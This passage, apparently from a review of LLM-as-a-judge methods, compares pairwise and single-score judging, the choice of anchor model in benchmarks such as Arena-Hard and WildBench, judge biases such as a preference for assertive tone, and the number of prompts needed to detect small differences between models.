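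Judging both orders and recording disagreements as ties creates more such cases. The *TrustJudge* method avoids this by adding each outcome's probabilities across both orders. Suppose the judge gives A a 60% chance of being better, B 30% and a tie 10%, and after the answers are swapped it gives A 40%, B 50% and a tie 10%. The most likely verdict changes from A to B, which would normally be recorded as a tie. The sums are 1.0 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.2 for a tie, so A wins.

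This reduced the share of sets with a violation from 24.3% to 6.0% for GPT-4o and from 15.2% to 4.4% for Llama-3.1-70B. Some of that improvement is automatic, because fewer ties leave fewer ways to break the rule. But GPT-4o's verdicts also matched human-reviewed ones 81.5% of the time, up from 78.7%, so the method wasn't just breaking ties at random.

Cycles on single prompts rarely lead to cycles between models overall. Xu and colleagues found none among their 20 models when they used both answer orders and two calls per order. With one call in random order, they found one, in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B. Win rates can be slightly inconsistent even without a cycle. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o split their comparisons evenly, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so GPT-4-Turbo should also have beaten Opus 68% of the time, but it won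 72%. Such gaps are one reason a ranking can change with the choice of anchor.

### When scores and comparisons disagree

A judge can score answer A higher than answer B, but prefer B when it sees both. *TrustJudge* tested how often this happens, using 10,800 pairs of answers and scores from 1 to 5. GPT-4o's scores and comparisons conflicted in 28.0% of pairs, and Llama-3.1-70B's in 23.3%.

Only some of these are contradictions, namely the pairs where the higher-scored answer loses the direct comparison. The count also includes pairs where the scores differ but the comparison is a tie, and pairs where both answers get the same score, such as 4, but the judge prefers one when comparing them directly. There, the judge may have seen a difference too small for a five-point scale. The headline figures don't separate the contradictions from the other pairs.

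Using expected scores on a 100-point scale lowered the conflict rate to 22.6% for GPT-4o and 14.9% for Llama-3.1-70B. Coarse scores therefore explain part of the disagreement, but most of it remained with the finer scale.

### Two hybrids

JudgeArena combines the two formats in a single prompt. In *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026), the judge sees both answers and gives each a score from 0 to 10. A formula then turns the difference into a preference:

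$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.3\,(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If answer A scores 8 and answer B scores 6, A has a 65% chance of being preferred. Scores of 10 and 9 give 57%, and 10 and 1 give 94%. These probabilities follow the Bradley–Terry curve, with each point of difference worth about 52 Elo points. The scores allow finer distinctions than five verdicts, but they aren't single-score grades, because the judge has seen both answers and can set one score in relation to the other. Position bias is still possible. The software can present the answers in both orders, but Lushtaku and colleagues used only one when they tested eight open models.

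One test of the method replaced the human votes in 2,000 arena battles between 20 models with verdicts from an open judge, Gemma 4 31B, and computed new ratings. These differed from the ratings based on human votes by 54 points on average. An error of that size would make one of two equally strong models appear to win 58% of the time. The method is probably good enough to tell a weak model from a strong one, but not to order the models at the top of a leaderboard.

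To save money, WB-Elo derives its comparisons from scores the judge gives each answer separately. According to *WB-Elo Computation*, a note from the WildBench project, comparing all pairs of 50 models would cost about $18,000, while grading each model separately costs $250. For every prompt and pair of models, the model with the higher score wins a virtual match if it leads by at least three points, and otherwise the match is a tie.

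This margin filters out noise, but it also discards a lot of information. If one model got an 8 on every prompt and another got a 6, they would tie on all 1,024 prompts. The virtual matches also add no evidence beyond the original grades. With fifty models, the method turns 51,200 grades into about 1.25 million matches.

The matches then update Elo ratings. Models already in the arena start from their arena rating, and all others start from 1,000, so a high correlation between WB-Elo and arena ratings partly reflects these starting values. Their influence depends on the number of matches and on K, which scales each update. If an arena model at 1,200 ties with a newcomer at 1,000 and K is 10, each rating moves only 2.6 points toward the other, so it takes many ties to close the gap.

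On WildBench's September 2024 leaderboard, Athene-70B and GPT-4o had nearly the same overall score, 59.5 and 59.3, but their WB-Elo ratings before any length correction were 1,198 and 1,237. Different starting values could explain this gap, but so could the three-point margin. A fairer test of WB-Elo would use only models that started at 1,000 and received their arena ratings later.

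## Does it matter which model the others are compared with?

A benchmark that compares every model with the same anchor relies on the assumption that the choice of anchor changes the models' scores but not their order. If two models are compared with the same anchor on the same prompts, the better one should win more often, whichever anchor is used.

In practice, the order changes with the anchor. Xu and colleagues ranked their 20 models on AlpacaEval's prompts 20 times, using a different model as the anchor each time. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank in all 20 rankings. Many of these changes may be small, since two closely matched models that swap places both change rank.

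In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) did the same with 18 models and compared the results with arena ratings. For most strong judges, a stronger anchor gave a lower correlation. They did not determine why, but advised caution in choosing an anchor.

### Twenty-two anchors

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far. It used the 750 prompts in Arena-Hard v2.0, of which 500 are hard prompts, such as software and maths problems, and 250 are creative writing prompts. Five open-weight judges compared the answers of 22 models, two at a time. With 231 pairs of models, each judge made 173,250 comparisons, for a total of 866,250.

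These verdicts yield two kinds of ranking. A single-anchor ranking uses only the 21 pairs that include the anchor, while the all-pairs ranking comes from fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the verdicts on all pairs. For each judge, the researchers calculated Kendall's tau between the all-pairs ranking and each of the 22 single-anchor rankings.

With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best anchor was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model, with a tau of 0.957. The worst was o3, the top-ranked model, with 0.818. Five of the 231 pairs were in the wrong order when Gemma was the anchor, compared with 21 when o3 was. Tau was low for the strongest and weakest anchors and high for those ranked in between.

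The evidence against strong anchors is more consistent than the evidence against weak ones. o3, a strong model, was the worst anchor for all five judges, with a tau of only 0.662 when GPT-OSS 120B was the judge. Llama 4 Maverick, a low-ranked model, was a poor anchor for three judges but better than average for the other two, which may have ranked it differently.

A weak anchor distorted the ranking far more in a smaller test on AlpacaEval's prompts. The 11 models ranged from Falcon 40B, an early open model, to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With Falcon as the anchor, 11 of the 55 pairs of models were in the wrong order, and tau fell to 0.600. With either Mixtral 8x22B or Qwen2 72B as the anchor, only one pair was in the wrong order. With a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, the kind of model AlpacaEval itself uses as its anchor, six pairs were.

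### Why extreme anchors do badly

If o3 is the anchor and writes a better program than both Gemma and Qwen, both lose, and the prompt doesn't show which of the two did better. DeepSeek-V3 preferred o3's answer to every other model's on about 500 of the 750 prompts. A very weak anchor also makes it hard to tell the other models apart, because nearly every model beats it.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues measure this with an anchor's informativeness. For every prompt and every pair of models, they check whether the two models got different verdicts against the anchor. Informativeness is the share of cases in which they did:

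$$I = \frac{\text{cases with different verdicts}}{N \times M(M-1)/2}$$

Suppose four models are each compared with the anchor on one prompt, and one wins, two lose slightly and one loses clearly. Only the two slight losers have the same verdict, so five of the six pairs of models are informative. If all four lose clearly, no pair is informative.

| Anchor (judge: DeepSeek-V3) | Informativeness | Tau with all-pairs ranking | Tau with arena ratings |
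|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Mini | 61.1% | 0.948 | 0.486 |
| Qwen3 32B | 59.0% | 0.905 | 0.581 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 57.8% | 0.957 | 0.514 |
| Qwen3 235B | 57.6% | 0.844 | 0.571 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.9% | 0.827 | 0.448 |
| o3 | 45.5% | 0.818 | 0.324 |

If the judge gave only wins and losses, informativeness could hardly exceed 50%. Even the ideal anchor, which would beat half the models and lose to the other half, would produce different results for two randomly chosen models only about half the time. The measured values are higher because the judge also distinguishes slight wins and losses from clear ones.

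o3 failed to beat at least one model on about 250 prompts, a third of the benchmark. Those prompts can account for at most 33 points of its 45.5%, so the rest must come from the distinction between slight and clear losses. But the study's rankings count only wins, ties and losses, so with o3 as the anchor, at least two-thirds of the prompts have no effect on the order of the other models.

Across the 22 anchors, informativeness explains 59% of the variation in their tau with the all-pairs ranking. It is more useful for ruling out bad anchors than for picking the best one. Gemma had the highest tau but only average informativeness.

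### How many prompts are enough?

Suppose model A really is slightly better than model B, and does better against the anchor on 55% of the prompts where their verdicts differ. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated how many prompts a benchmark needs to detect this lead. They used a sign test, which ignores ties and asks whether A's share of the remaining prompts is too high to be luck. They allowed a 5% chance of a false alarm and required an 80% chance of detecting a real lead. The standard formula, with p as A's share, is

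$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.5 + 0.842\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. For p = 0.55 the fraction is about 24.83, and its square, rounded up, is 617. All 617 prompts must be informative, so the benchmark needs 617 divided by the anchor's informativeness, or 1,012 prompts for the most informative anchor and 1,372 for o3.

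| A's share of informative prompts | Informative prompts needed | Total at 61% informativeness | Total at 45% informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 70% | 37 | 61 | 83 |

Arena-Hard v2.0 has 750 prompts, enough to reliably detect a 60% share but not a 55% one. By the formula, the smallest share it can reliably detect is about 56% with the best anchor and 57% with o3. If only wins, ties and losses count, using o3 leaves at most 250 informative prompts, and the smallest detectable share rises to 58%. By this calculation, even a very bad anchor raises that threshold by only a point or two, but this can affect many pairs on a leaderboard with many close rivals.

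The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also uses the size of each difference, needs fewer prompts than the sign test. For a 55% share and average informativeness, it needs 930 prompts, estimated by simulation, compared with 1,143 for the sign test. Both figures are approximate because informativeness is an average over all pairs. Similar models probably get the same verdict more often than average, so they may need more prompts.

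Comparing A and B directly avoids much of this waste. It requires 617 prompts on which the judge picks a winner, with one call per prompt instead of two.

### The gap to human votes

Matching the all-pairs ranking only shows that an anchor reproduces the ranking the judge would have produced with more comparisons. The researchers therefore also compared every ranking with the arena ratings of 11 September 2025, and these correlations were much lower.

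| Judge | All pairs | Average of 22 anchors | Best anchor | Worst anchor (o3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.514 | 0.510 | 0.590 | 0.305 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.495 | 0.480 | 0.581 | 0.324 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.429 | 0.415 | 0.505 | 0.295 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.419 | 0.413 | 0.495 | 0.200 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.333 | 0.343 | 0.419 | 0.257 |

DeepSeek's average of 0.480 means a typical single-anchor ranking puts 74% of model pairs in the arena's order, compared with 50% for random ordering. Comparing all pairs takes eleven times as many judgments and raises the share to 75%. For Qwen3 8B, the all-pairs ranking agrees slightly less with the arena's than the average single-anchor ranking does.

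The anchor that best reproduces the all-pairs ranking is also not necessarily the one closest to human votes. Qwen3 235B was DeepSeek's third-worst anchor for reproducing the all-pairs ranking but its second-best for matching human votes. Six of the 22 anchors came closer to the arena ratings than the full tournament did. Some of that is surely luck, and nobody could have known beforehand which six they would be.

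Adding prompts doesn't close the gap with the arena either. As the number of prompts rose from 50 to 750, the average single-anchor ranking moved closer to the arena's and roughly caught up with the all-pairs ranking at about 600. The all-pairs ranking's correlation with the arena hardly changed. If random error were the main problem, more prompts should have raised that correlation. The judges and the arena's voters more likely differ systematically, in what they prefer or in the prompts they see.

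Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the choice of anchor matters about as much as the choice of judge. The all-pairs tau differs by 0.181 between the best and worst judge. The difference between the best and worst anchor is 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the judge. This comparison slightly exaggerates the anchor's relative effect, because the extremes of 22 anchors will tend to lie further apart than the extremes of five judges. Standard deviations, which are less sensitive to this, are 0.04 to 0.07 across anchors and about 0.07 across judges, which still supports the conclusion.

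Neither choice explains why the correlations are so low overall. In Xu and colleagues' test with older models, both methods reached a tau above 0.82 with the arena. The drop from that level to about 0.5 is larger than the difference between the best and worst anchor for any of the five judges.

### WildBench's three anchors

Lin and colleagues were already concerned in 2024 that a single anchor could give noisy and biased results, so WildBench uses a strong, a medium and a weak one. In its results, the strong anchor, GPT-4-Turbo, hides a difference between two open models. DBRX and Llama-2-70B-chat score almost the same against it, at −57.3 and −56.9. Against the weaker Claude-3-Haiku, DBRX scores −16.3 and Llama-2-70B-chat scores −23.6. DBRX also has the higher arena rating.

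Yet the choice of anchor hardly affected the correlation with arena ratings, which in this case came from votes on hard English prompts:

| Anchor | Pearson, top 6 models | Pearson, all 14 models | Spearman, all 14 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo (strong) | 0.974 | 0.961 | 0.965 |
| Claude-3-Haiku (medium) | 0.985 | 0.974 | 0.982 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat (weak) | 0.976 | 0.965 | 0.965 |
| Average of all three | 0.984 | 0.973 | 0.978 |

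The medium anchor did best, as the inverted U predicts, but six models are far too few to confirm it. By Fisher's method, the 95% interval is 0.78 to 0.997 for GPT-4-Turbo and 0.86 to 0.998 for Claude-3-Haiku. The order also changed when Lin and colleagues penalized long answers. GPT-4-Turbo became the best anchor for the top six, at 0.992, and Claude-3-Haiku became the worst, at 0.973.

The differences may be small because WildBench's models varied more in quality, so that any anchor could put them in roughly the right order. The 14 models had arena ratings from 980 to 1,251, so voters would prefer the best model to the worst 83% of the time. This spread probably does help explain why all the correlations are high. Gao and colleagues found that agreement with the arena gets much worse when only closely rated pairs count.

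But a wide spread among the models doesn't explain why the anchors performed so similarly. The top six models were only about 108 points apart, and their correlations were just as close together. In the AlpacaEval test with Falcon 40B, a wide spread made the choice of anchor matter more, because a more varied group contains more extreme anchors.

The small number of anchors is probably a better explanation. Even in the 2026 study, 15 of DeepSeek's 22 anchors had a tau with the arena between 0.44 and 0.52, so three anchors picked at random would often have had similar taus. WildBench's scores also count a clear loss as worse than a slight one, which preserves some of the information that would otherwise be lost with a strong anchor. A direct test would need to compare WildBench's models with many anchors and report Kendall's tau for each.

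Using several anchors is safe but requires more comparisons. WildBench's three-anchor average did no better than Claude-3-Haiku alone. In the 2026 study, rankings based on one randomly chosen anchor had an average tau of 0.92 with the all-pairs ranking. Adding all the other anchors can raise that by at most 0.08, while choosing o3 as the single anchor lowers it by 0.10.

### Choosing an anchor

Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend avoiding an outside anchor where possible. Someone testing a new training method can compare it directly with the method it is meant to improve on, as long as they draw no conclusions about other pairs. With three models, comparing all pairs takes three judgments per prompt, the same as comparing each with an outside anchor. With more models, researchers may still need only a few comparisons rather than a full ranking.

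For a full ranking, they suggest using an existing leaderboard to find a model in the middle, then checking its informativeness on a small sample and reporting it with the results. Ten prompts were enough for a good estimate. With as few as three models to compare, the estimates had a correlation of at least 0.86 with the values from the full benchmark, and they reliably identified the worst anchors. Gao and colleagues found that any money left for more judgments is better spent on more prompts than on more opponents per prompt.

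This advice has been tested mainly against the judges' own all-pairs rankings. Human votes also support avoiding o3, but they give much weaker support for preferring one mid-ranked model to another. All five judges were open-weight models, although the researchers expect commercial ones to behave similarly.

Whether an anchor is mediocre also depends on which models are being ranked. For a group of top models, the best anchor is itself a top model, and a leaderboard's anchor can become outdated as stronger models arrive. For its hard prompts, Arena-Hard v2.0 uses o3 Mini, the most informative anchor in the study. For creative writing it uses Gemini 2.0 Flash, but *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reproduces results in which 18 models already rank above it. Changing the anchor, like changing the judge, requires judging every model's stored answers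 again.

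## Which format judges the same answers more reliably?

The first large test of both formats found almost no difference between them. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had six models answer MT-Bench's 80 questions. GPT-4 judged the answers in both formats, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. In the pairwise format, GPT-4 saw each pair in both orders, and the result counted as a tie if its two verdicts differed. In the single-score format, the answer with the higher score won.

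| Agreement on the first question of each conversation | All votes | Only votes where both sides picked a winner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's comparisons and people | 66% | 85% |
| GPT-4's single scores and people | 60% | 85% |
| Two different people | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4's comparisons and its single scores | 70% | 97% |

When the judge and the person both picked a winner, the two formats matched human choices equally often. The six-point gap in the first column comes from ties, which single scores produce more often. The pattern was nearly the same on 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, where agreement excluding ties was 87% for comparisons and 85% for single scores.

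Zheng and colleagues expected single scores to miss subtle differences between answers and to shift more than comparisons if the judge model changed. But comparing every pair of models takes many more calls to the judge, so MT-Bench adopted single scores.

Research on human raters also favored pairwise comparisons. According to *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017), people who give direct ratings need careful training, and their scales can still change from day to day. Comparisons generally detect smaller differences than direct ratings. Snorkel AI's *JudgmentBench* (2026) tests both formats on practicing lawyers.

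But the 85% figure comes mostly from easy cases. The six models ranged from LLaMA-13B, with an average MT-Bench score of 2.6 out of 10, to GPT-4 itself, with 9.0. GPT-4 agreed with people nearly every time when two models were far apart, but only about 70% of the time when they were close. Later studies therefore concentrated on answers that are hard to tell apart.

### When comparisons find what scores miss

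Missed differences matter most when a judge picks the best of several answers to one prompt, a task developers call best-of-n selection. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) tested GPT-5 on this task with 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena.

Each prompt had four similar answers from Llama models and a fifth, deliberately bad one for control tests. The dataset included a reference score for every answer. Landesberg treated these scores as the truth but described them as only a proxy for real quality.

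GPT-5 could give any grade from 0 to 100 but used only about 20, and two similar answers to the same prompt got the same grade 67% of the time. Its grades had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average. Some prompts get better answers from every model, and a judge can reach much of the 0.47 correlation by recognizing those prompts, which doesn't help it choose between answers to the same prompt.

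Landesberg then gave GPT-5 7,000 pairs of answers and compared its direct verdicts with the verdicts that its single scores implied.

| GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs | Ties | Correct when it picked a winner | Correct, counting a tie as half | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single scores | 59.8% | 75.2% | 60.5% | 21.1% |
| Comparisons | 3.9% | 81.1% | 80.6% | 61.2% |

Recovery is the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge achieved. Random choices score 0% and perfect ones 100%, so with two answers, recovery here equals twice the accuracy minus 100%. Of the 7,000 pairs, 500 contain a deliberately bad answer, which makes both formats look somewhat better than they would on close pairs alone.

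Most of the improvement came from breaking ties. On 3,662 pairs, the single scores tied although the reference scores favored one answer. When GPT-5 saw both answers together, it picked a winner in 98% of these cases, with an accuracy of 78.5%, slightly higher than that of the single scores on the pairs they did separate. Accuracy on the tied pairs ranged from 66% for those with similar reference scores to 94% for those with very different ones. GPT-5 could evidently detect many differences that its single scores didn't reflect.

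Pairwise comparison lost its advantage in a small test where the judge compared all six possible pairs of four answers per prompt. With GPT-4.1-mini and 100 prompts, comparisons recovered 12.3% of the possible gain and single scores recovered 26.2%. With GPT-5 and 40 prompts, comparisons recovered 68.6% and single scores 79.8%. Comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens as single scores.

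These samples are too small to settle much. GPT-5's single scores recovered only 21.0% in the main four-answer test, so the result evidently depends a lot on the set-up. In a larger exploratory test with 3,741 prompts, comparisons did better than single scores, by 51.3% to 20.7%, but hardly any of those prompts had all six comparisons. A gain on pairs may not carry over to choosing one answer out of four.

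Using a better judge may also help as much as changing the format. On a shared sample of 500 prompts, choosing among four answers by single score recovered 69.4% of the possible gain with GPT-5.2 as the judge, 47.7% with Claude Sonnet 4, and 23.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### When comparisons reward the wrong thing

Detecting small differences between answers is useful only if those differences matter. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) introduced differences that shouldn't matter and measured how they affected each format's judgments.

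One study took pairs of MT-Bench answers, recorded which answer in each pair a judge preferred, and had another model rewrite the losing answer in a new tone without changing its facts or correcting its mistakes. The rewrites were assertive, wordy and complex, or very polite and agreeable. If the judge then preferred the rewritten answer, the study counted a flip. The pairwise judges saw each pair in both orders, and the single scores were expected scores on a scale from 1 to 7.

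| Judge | Flips in comparisons | Flips in single scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.8% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.8% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38.0% | 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.3% | 8.9% |

On average, about 35% of pairwise preferences flipped, compared with 9% of preferences based on single scores. All three tones had about the same effect, and the large judges did no better than the small ones.

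A low flip rate doesn't prove that single scores are accurate, because a judge that gave every answer a 5 would never flip. Tripathi and colleagues partly addressed this with a second test, which used 400 prompts with formatting rules that a program can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs or including certain keywords. They instructed the judges to consider only these rules.

When two answers both followed every rule, their single scores matched in 85% to 93% of cases. The pairwise judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7%, although their prompt allowed ties. They usually picked the answer with the planted style.

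When one answer broke the rules, judges could usually identify it in either format. But when the researchers made the faulty answer sound more assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply, especially if the answer broke only one or two of its three rules. Single scores remained about as accurate as before, so they did distinguish between answers, at least on this task. However, formatting rules suit single-score grading unusually well, because a judge can check whether an essay has three paragraphs without seeing another essay.

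Tripathi and colleagues also tried to manipulate a leaderboard of the six MT-Bench models. They made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive and had the judge evaluate them again. The three models climbed considerably in the pairwise ranking but much less in the single-score ranking.

The single-score ranking may be wrong even though it is hard to manipulate. Before any rewriting, it placed GPT-4 among the bottom three models, although in 2023 both human voters and GPT-4's own single scores had put GPT-4 well ahead of the other five.

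All four judges were open models from 2024. The researchers excluded GPT models because these had helped create the data, showed strong position bias, and didn't provide the probabilities the method needs.

### The same judge on ordinary and misleading pairs

In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) tested GPT judges on pairs where one answer really was better. RewardBench-Chat supplied 358 fairly ordinary pairs of chat answers. LLMBar-Adversarial supplied 319 pairs in which one answer follows the user's instruction and the other looks better but doesn't quite do what the user wanted.

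In one LLMBar pair, the user asks for an example of artificial intelligence. One answer describes a robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room and plans its route. The other lists self-driving cars, voice assistants, medical diagnosis, automated trading and more. The list looks more thorough, but the user asked for one example. GPT-3.5-Turbo chose the list and praised its breadth.

| Judge | Ordinary pairs, single scores | Ordinary pairs, comparisons | Misleading pairs, single scores | Misleading pairs, comparisons |
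|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.7% | 88.0% | 52.4% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.9% | 96.1% | 78.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4 | 88.6% | 95.8% | 82.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 90.2% | 93.9% | 87.8% | 85.9% |

All four judges were more accurate with comparisons than with single scores on ordinary pairs, but less accurate on misleading ones. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy when comparing the misleading pairs was well below the 50% that guessing would give.

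The format mattered most for the weakest judge. GPT-3.5-Turbo gained 12 points when it compared ordinary answers instead of scoring each one alone, and lost 16 when it compared misleading ones. GPT-4o gained 4 points on ordinary answers and lost 2 on misleading ones, a loss of only six of the 319 pairs. GPT-5, from August 2025, is the strongest judge in these direct tests, so the difference may be even smaller for the judges now in use.

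GPT-4o also matched more of the 1,131 human judgments of MT-Bench answers when it compared answers (69.4%) than when it graded them singly (52.3%). A coarse scale probably accounts for part of that gap, because ties were possible and Jeong and colleagues used the printed grades. In the table, they used expected scores, which rarely tie.

They explain this with the example of a job interview. An interviewer choosing between Alice and Bob for an engineering job may pick Alice because she speaks more fluently, even if Bob has better technical skills. Fluency is easy to compare, so it gets too much weight. It might hardly count if the interviewer assessed each candidate alone against the requirements of the job. But if both are equally fluent, seeing them together makes it easier to notice who is the better engineer.

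The judges' explanations give some support to this idea. Jeong and colleagues read 100 explanations that ended in the wrong verdict. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the answer it went on to choose, but gave the flaw too little weight. The 64 is a rough figure because the researchers did this reading themselves.

### Analyzing first, comparing second

This suggested a hybrid, which Jeong and colleagues call PRePair. The judge first writes an analysis of each answer without seeing the other. It then receives both answers and their analyses, and picks the better answer. In the vacuum cleaner example, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote in its separate analysis that the long list didn't provide the single example the user wanted, and it then chose correctly.

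| Judge | Misleading pairs, plain comparison | Misleading pairs, hybrid | MT-Bench, plain comparison | MT-Bench, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 36.1% | 54.2% | 60.7% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.0% | 78.1% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4 | 77.7% | 80.9% | 67.9% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4o | 85.9% | 86.2% | 69.4% | 69.5% |

The hybrid raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini on misleading pairs to the level of single scores. With it, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4 lost about three points on MT-Bench, while GPT-4o's results barely changed on either dataset.

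The improvement comes from having the judge analyze each answer without seeing the other. When GPT-4o-mini saw both answers before writing about each in turn, it scored only 68.7% on the misleading pairs, hardly better than with a plain comparison. Asking it for an explanation before the verdict lowered its accuracy to 63.0%.

The hybrid needs one extra call to the judge per answer. A benchmark can store each analysis and reuse it in every comparison that involves the answer, so a full tournament of 20 models needs only 20 extra calls per prompt on top of the 190 comparisons.

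### Repeating the same judgment

A judge can also grade the same answers differently when asked again. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how often this happens on 29 tasks, each with one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair 50 times and graded each answer 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10.

The flip rate here is the share of the 50 comparisons whose verdict differed from the most common one. It averaged 13.6% but varied widely across tasks. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, while eight of the 29 tasks had flip rates above 20% with each judge. The highest was 56%, on a reasoning task.

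The two answers meanwhile got almost the same grades, with averages over 50 gradings that differed by 0.19 points with one judge and 0.36 with the other. Neither judge gave significantly higher grades to one model's answers overall. Yagubyan concludes that forcing a choice can make one answer look like the clear winner when the difference is negligible.

This is a good reason to be cautious about single pairwise verdicts, but it doesn't show that single scores are more reliable. One grade had a margin of error of about 1.2 points, several times larger than the typical gap between the two answers. A developer who graded each answer once would often get the wrong order too, or a tie. The small gaps only became visible after 50 gradings, so comparing them with one pairwise verdict would be unfair.

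The low median also means that on about half of the tasks, the judges chose the same answer nearly every time, even though the scores were close. They may have consistently recognized a small advantage that could barely show in the scores, as GPT-5 did in Landesberg's test. Or they may have consistently favored an irrelevant feature, as in the test by Tripathi and colleagues. Yagubyan had no human verdicts on these answers, so we can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

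Some of the flips may come from position bias, since the order of the answers varied randomly between trials. Others come from randomness in how the model generates text, which developers can adjust. Setting it to zero reduced the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

Repeating the comparison and taking the majority verdict also helps. A single trial matched the majority of all 50 trials in 86.6% of cases, and the majority of 11 trials matched it in 95%. For the tasks with the highest flip rates, even 50 trials weren't enough to reach 95%. But the choice probably matters least for the pairs that flip most, and random flips harm a model ranking less than a consistent preference for an assertive tone does.

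### Ranking models with known accuracy

Questions with a correct answer offer the easiest test of whether such preferences spoil a whole ranking. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) used five benchmarks of such questions, including MMLU-Pro (a broad exam) and GSM8K (school maths problems). Between 10 and 27 models answered in their own words, and five judges, including o3 and two GPT-OSS models, compared the answers without seeing the solutions. The paper ranked the models with a Bradley–Terry fit to the verdicts, then compared that ranking with the ranking by accuracy.

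The two rankings were very similar. Kendall's tau was above 0.79 on every benchmark, which means at least about 90% of model pairs were in the same order in both. On four of the five benchmarks, only 6% to 9% of pairs were in a different order.

Remeli and Hardt also had judges grade one answer at a time as correct or incorrect. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, a judge that answered the questions well itself did about equally well in both formats. For a weak judge, comparing answers in pairs roughly halved the distance from the correct ranking, from 38.2% to 20%.

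A judge that lacks the correct answers can still rank models by accuracy, partly because more accurate models apparently also write answers that look better. In about 60% of the pairs, both answers were right or both were wrong, and the judges relied on superficial cues. A ranking from these pairs alone still had a tau of 0.68 with accuracy, compared with 0.80 for all pairs.

One such cue was needless repetition, which the researchers call echo. In pairs where both answers were right or both were wrong, it changed the judge's probability of preferring an answer from 81% to 29%. The effect disappeared when only one answer was correct. Correcting for style and for judges' preference for their own answers changed the rankings very little.

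This result favors comparisons, but it depends on more capable models also writing answers that look better, and a developer can break that link. The models in this study hadn't had their wrong answers rewritten to sound confident. When Tripathi and colleagues rewrote weak models' answers this way, the pairwise ranking changed considerably. Comparisons may also have a smaller advantage over ordinary single scores than they had here, because correctness is a clearer standard than the quality of a G20 essay, and a verdict of correct or incorrect is cruder than a ten-point scale.

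### What a win leaves out

A pairwise ranking can be misleading even if every verdict is right. Levtsov and Ustalov (2025) show this in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*. They used datasets with known answers, so they could decide each comparison by checking which output was closer to the truth, without a judge model. Any difference between the pairwise and single-score rankings therefore comes from how each method combines the results.

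The first dataset contains 63,812 online comments, with nine programs that each estimate how likely a comment is to be toxic. XGBoost was the least accurate, at 75%, but came first in the Bradley–Terry ranking. It only ever answered 0 or 1, so when it was right about a toxic comment, it narrowly beat a program that gave a more cautious 0.95. When it was wrong, it lost by a wide margin, but the ranking counted that as one loss regardless of the margin. XGBoost ranked first because it won more often than it lost.

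Rounding every program's answer to 0 or 1 removed this advantage. The Spearman correlation between the pairwise ranking and accuracy rose from −0.23 to 0.93, although 88% of the comparisons were now ties. There were so many comparisons that the other 12% were enough to produce this ranking. The accuracy figures are approximate because the researchers had to reconstruct the correct labels from the programs' majority answers.

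Rare failures have a similar effect. In another dataset, six systems rewrote texts to reverse their emotional tone, and Levtsov and Ustalov added long strings of random characters to 5% of the outputs. The damaged version of the best system fell behind the undamaged second-best system on average edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn an output into the correct text. In the pairwise ranking, the damaged version stayed ahead of all the other systems. Ruining 5% of a model's outputs can change the results of at most 5% of its comparisons, however bad those outputs are.

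A win rate doesn't measure how much worse the losing answer is. Levtsov and Ustalov count this in favor of comparisons, because an average score can hide a promising model that occasionally fails. But it would be a serious drawback for a developer choosing a model to give medical advice. A model that writes slightly better answers than its rival on 95 of 100 prompts and dangerous ones on the other five wins 95% of the comparisons. WildBench's five verdicts reduce this problem only a little, because a much worse answer counts against a model just twice as much as a slightly worse one.

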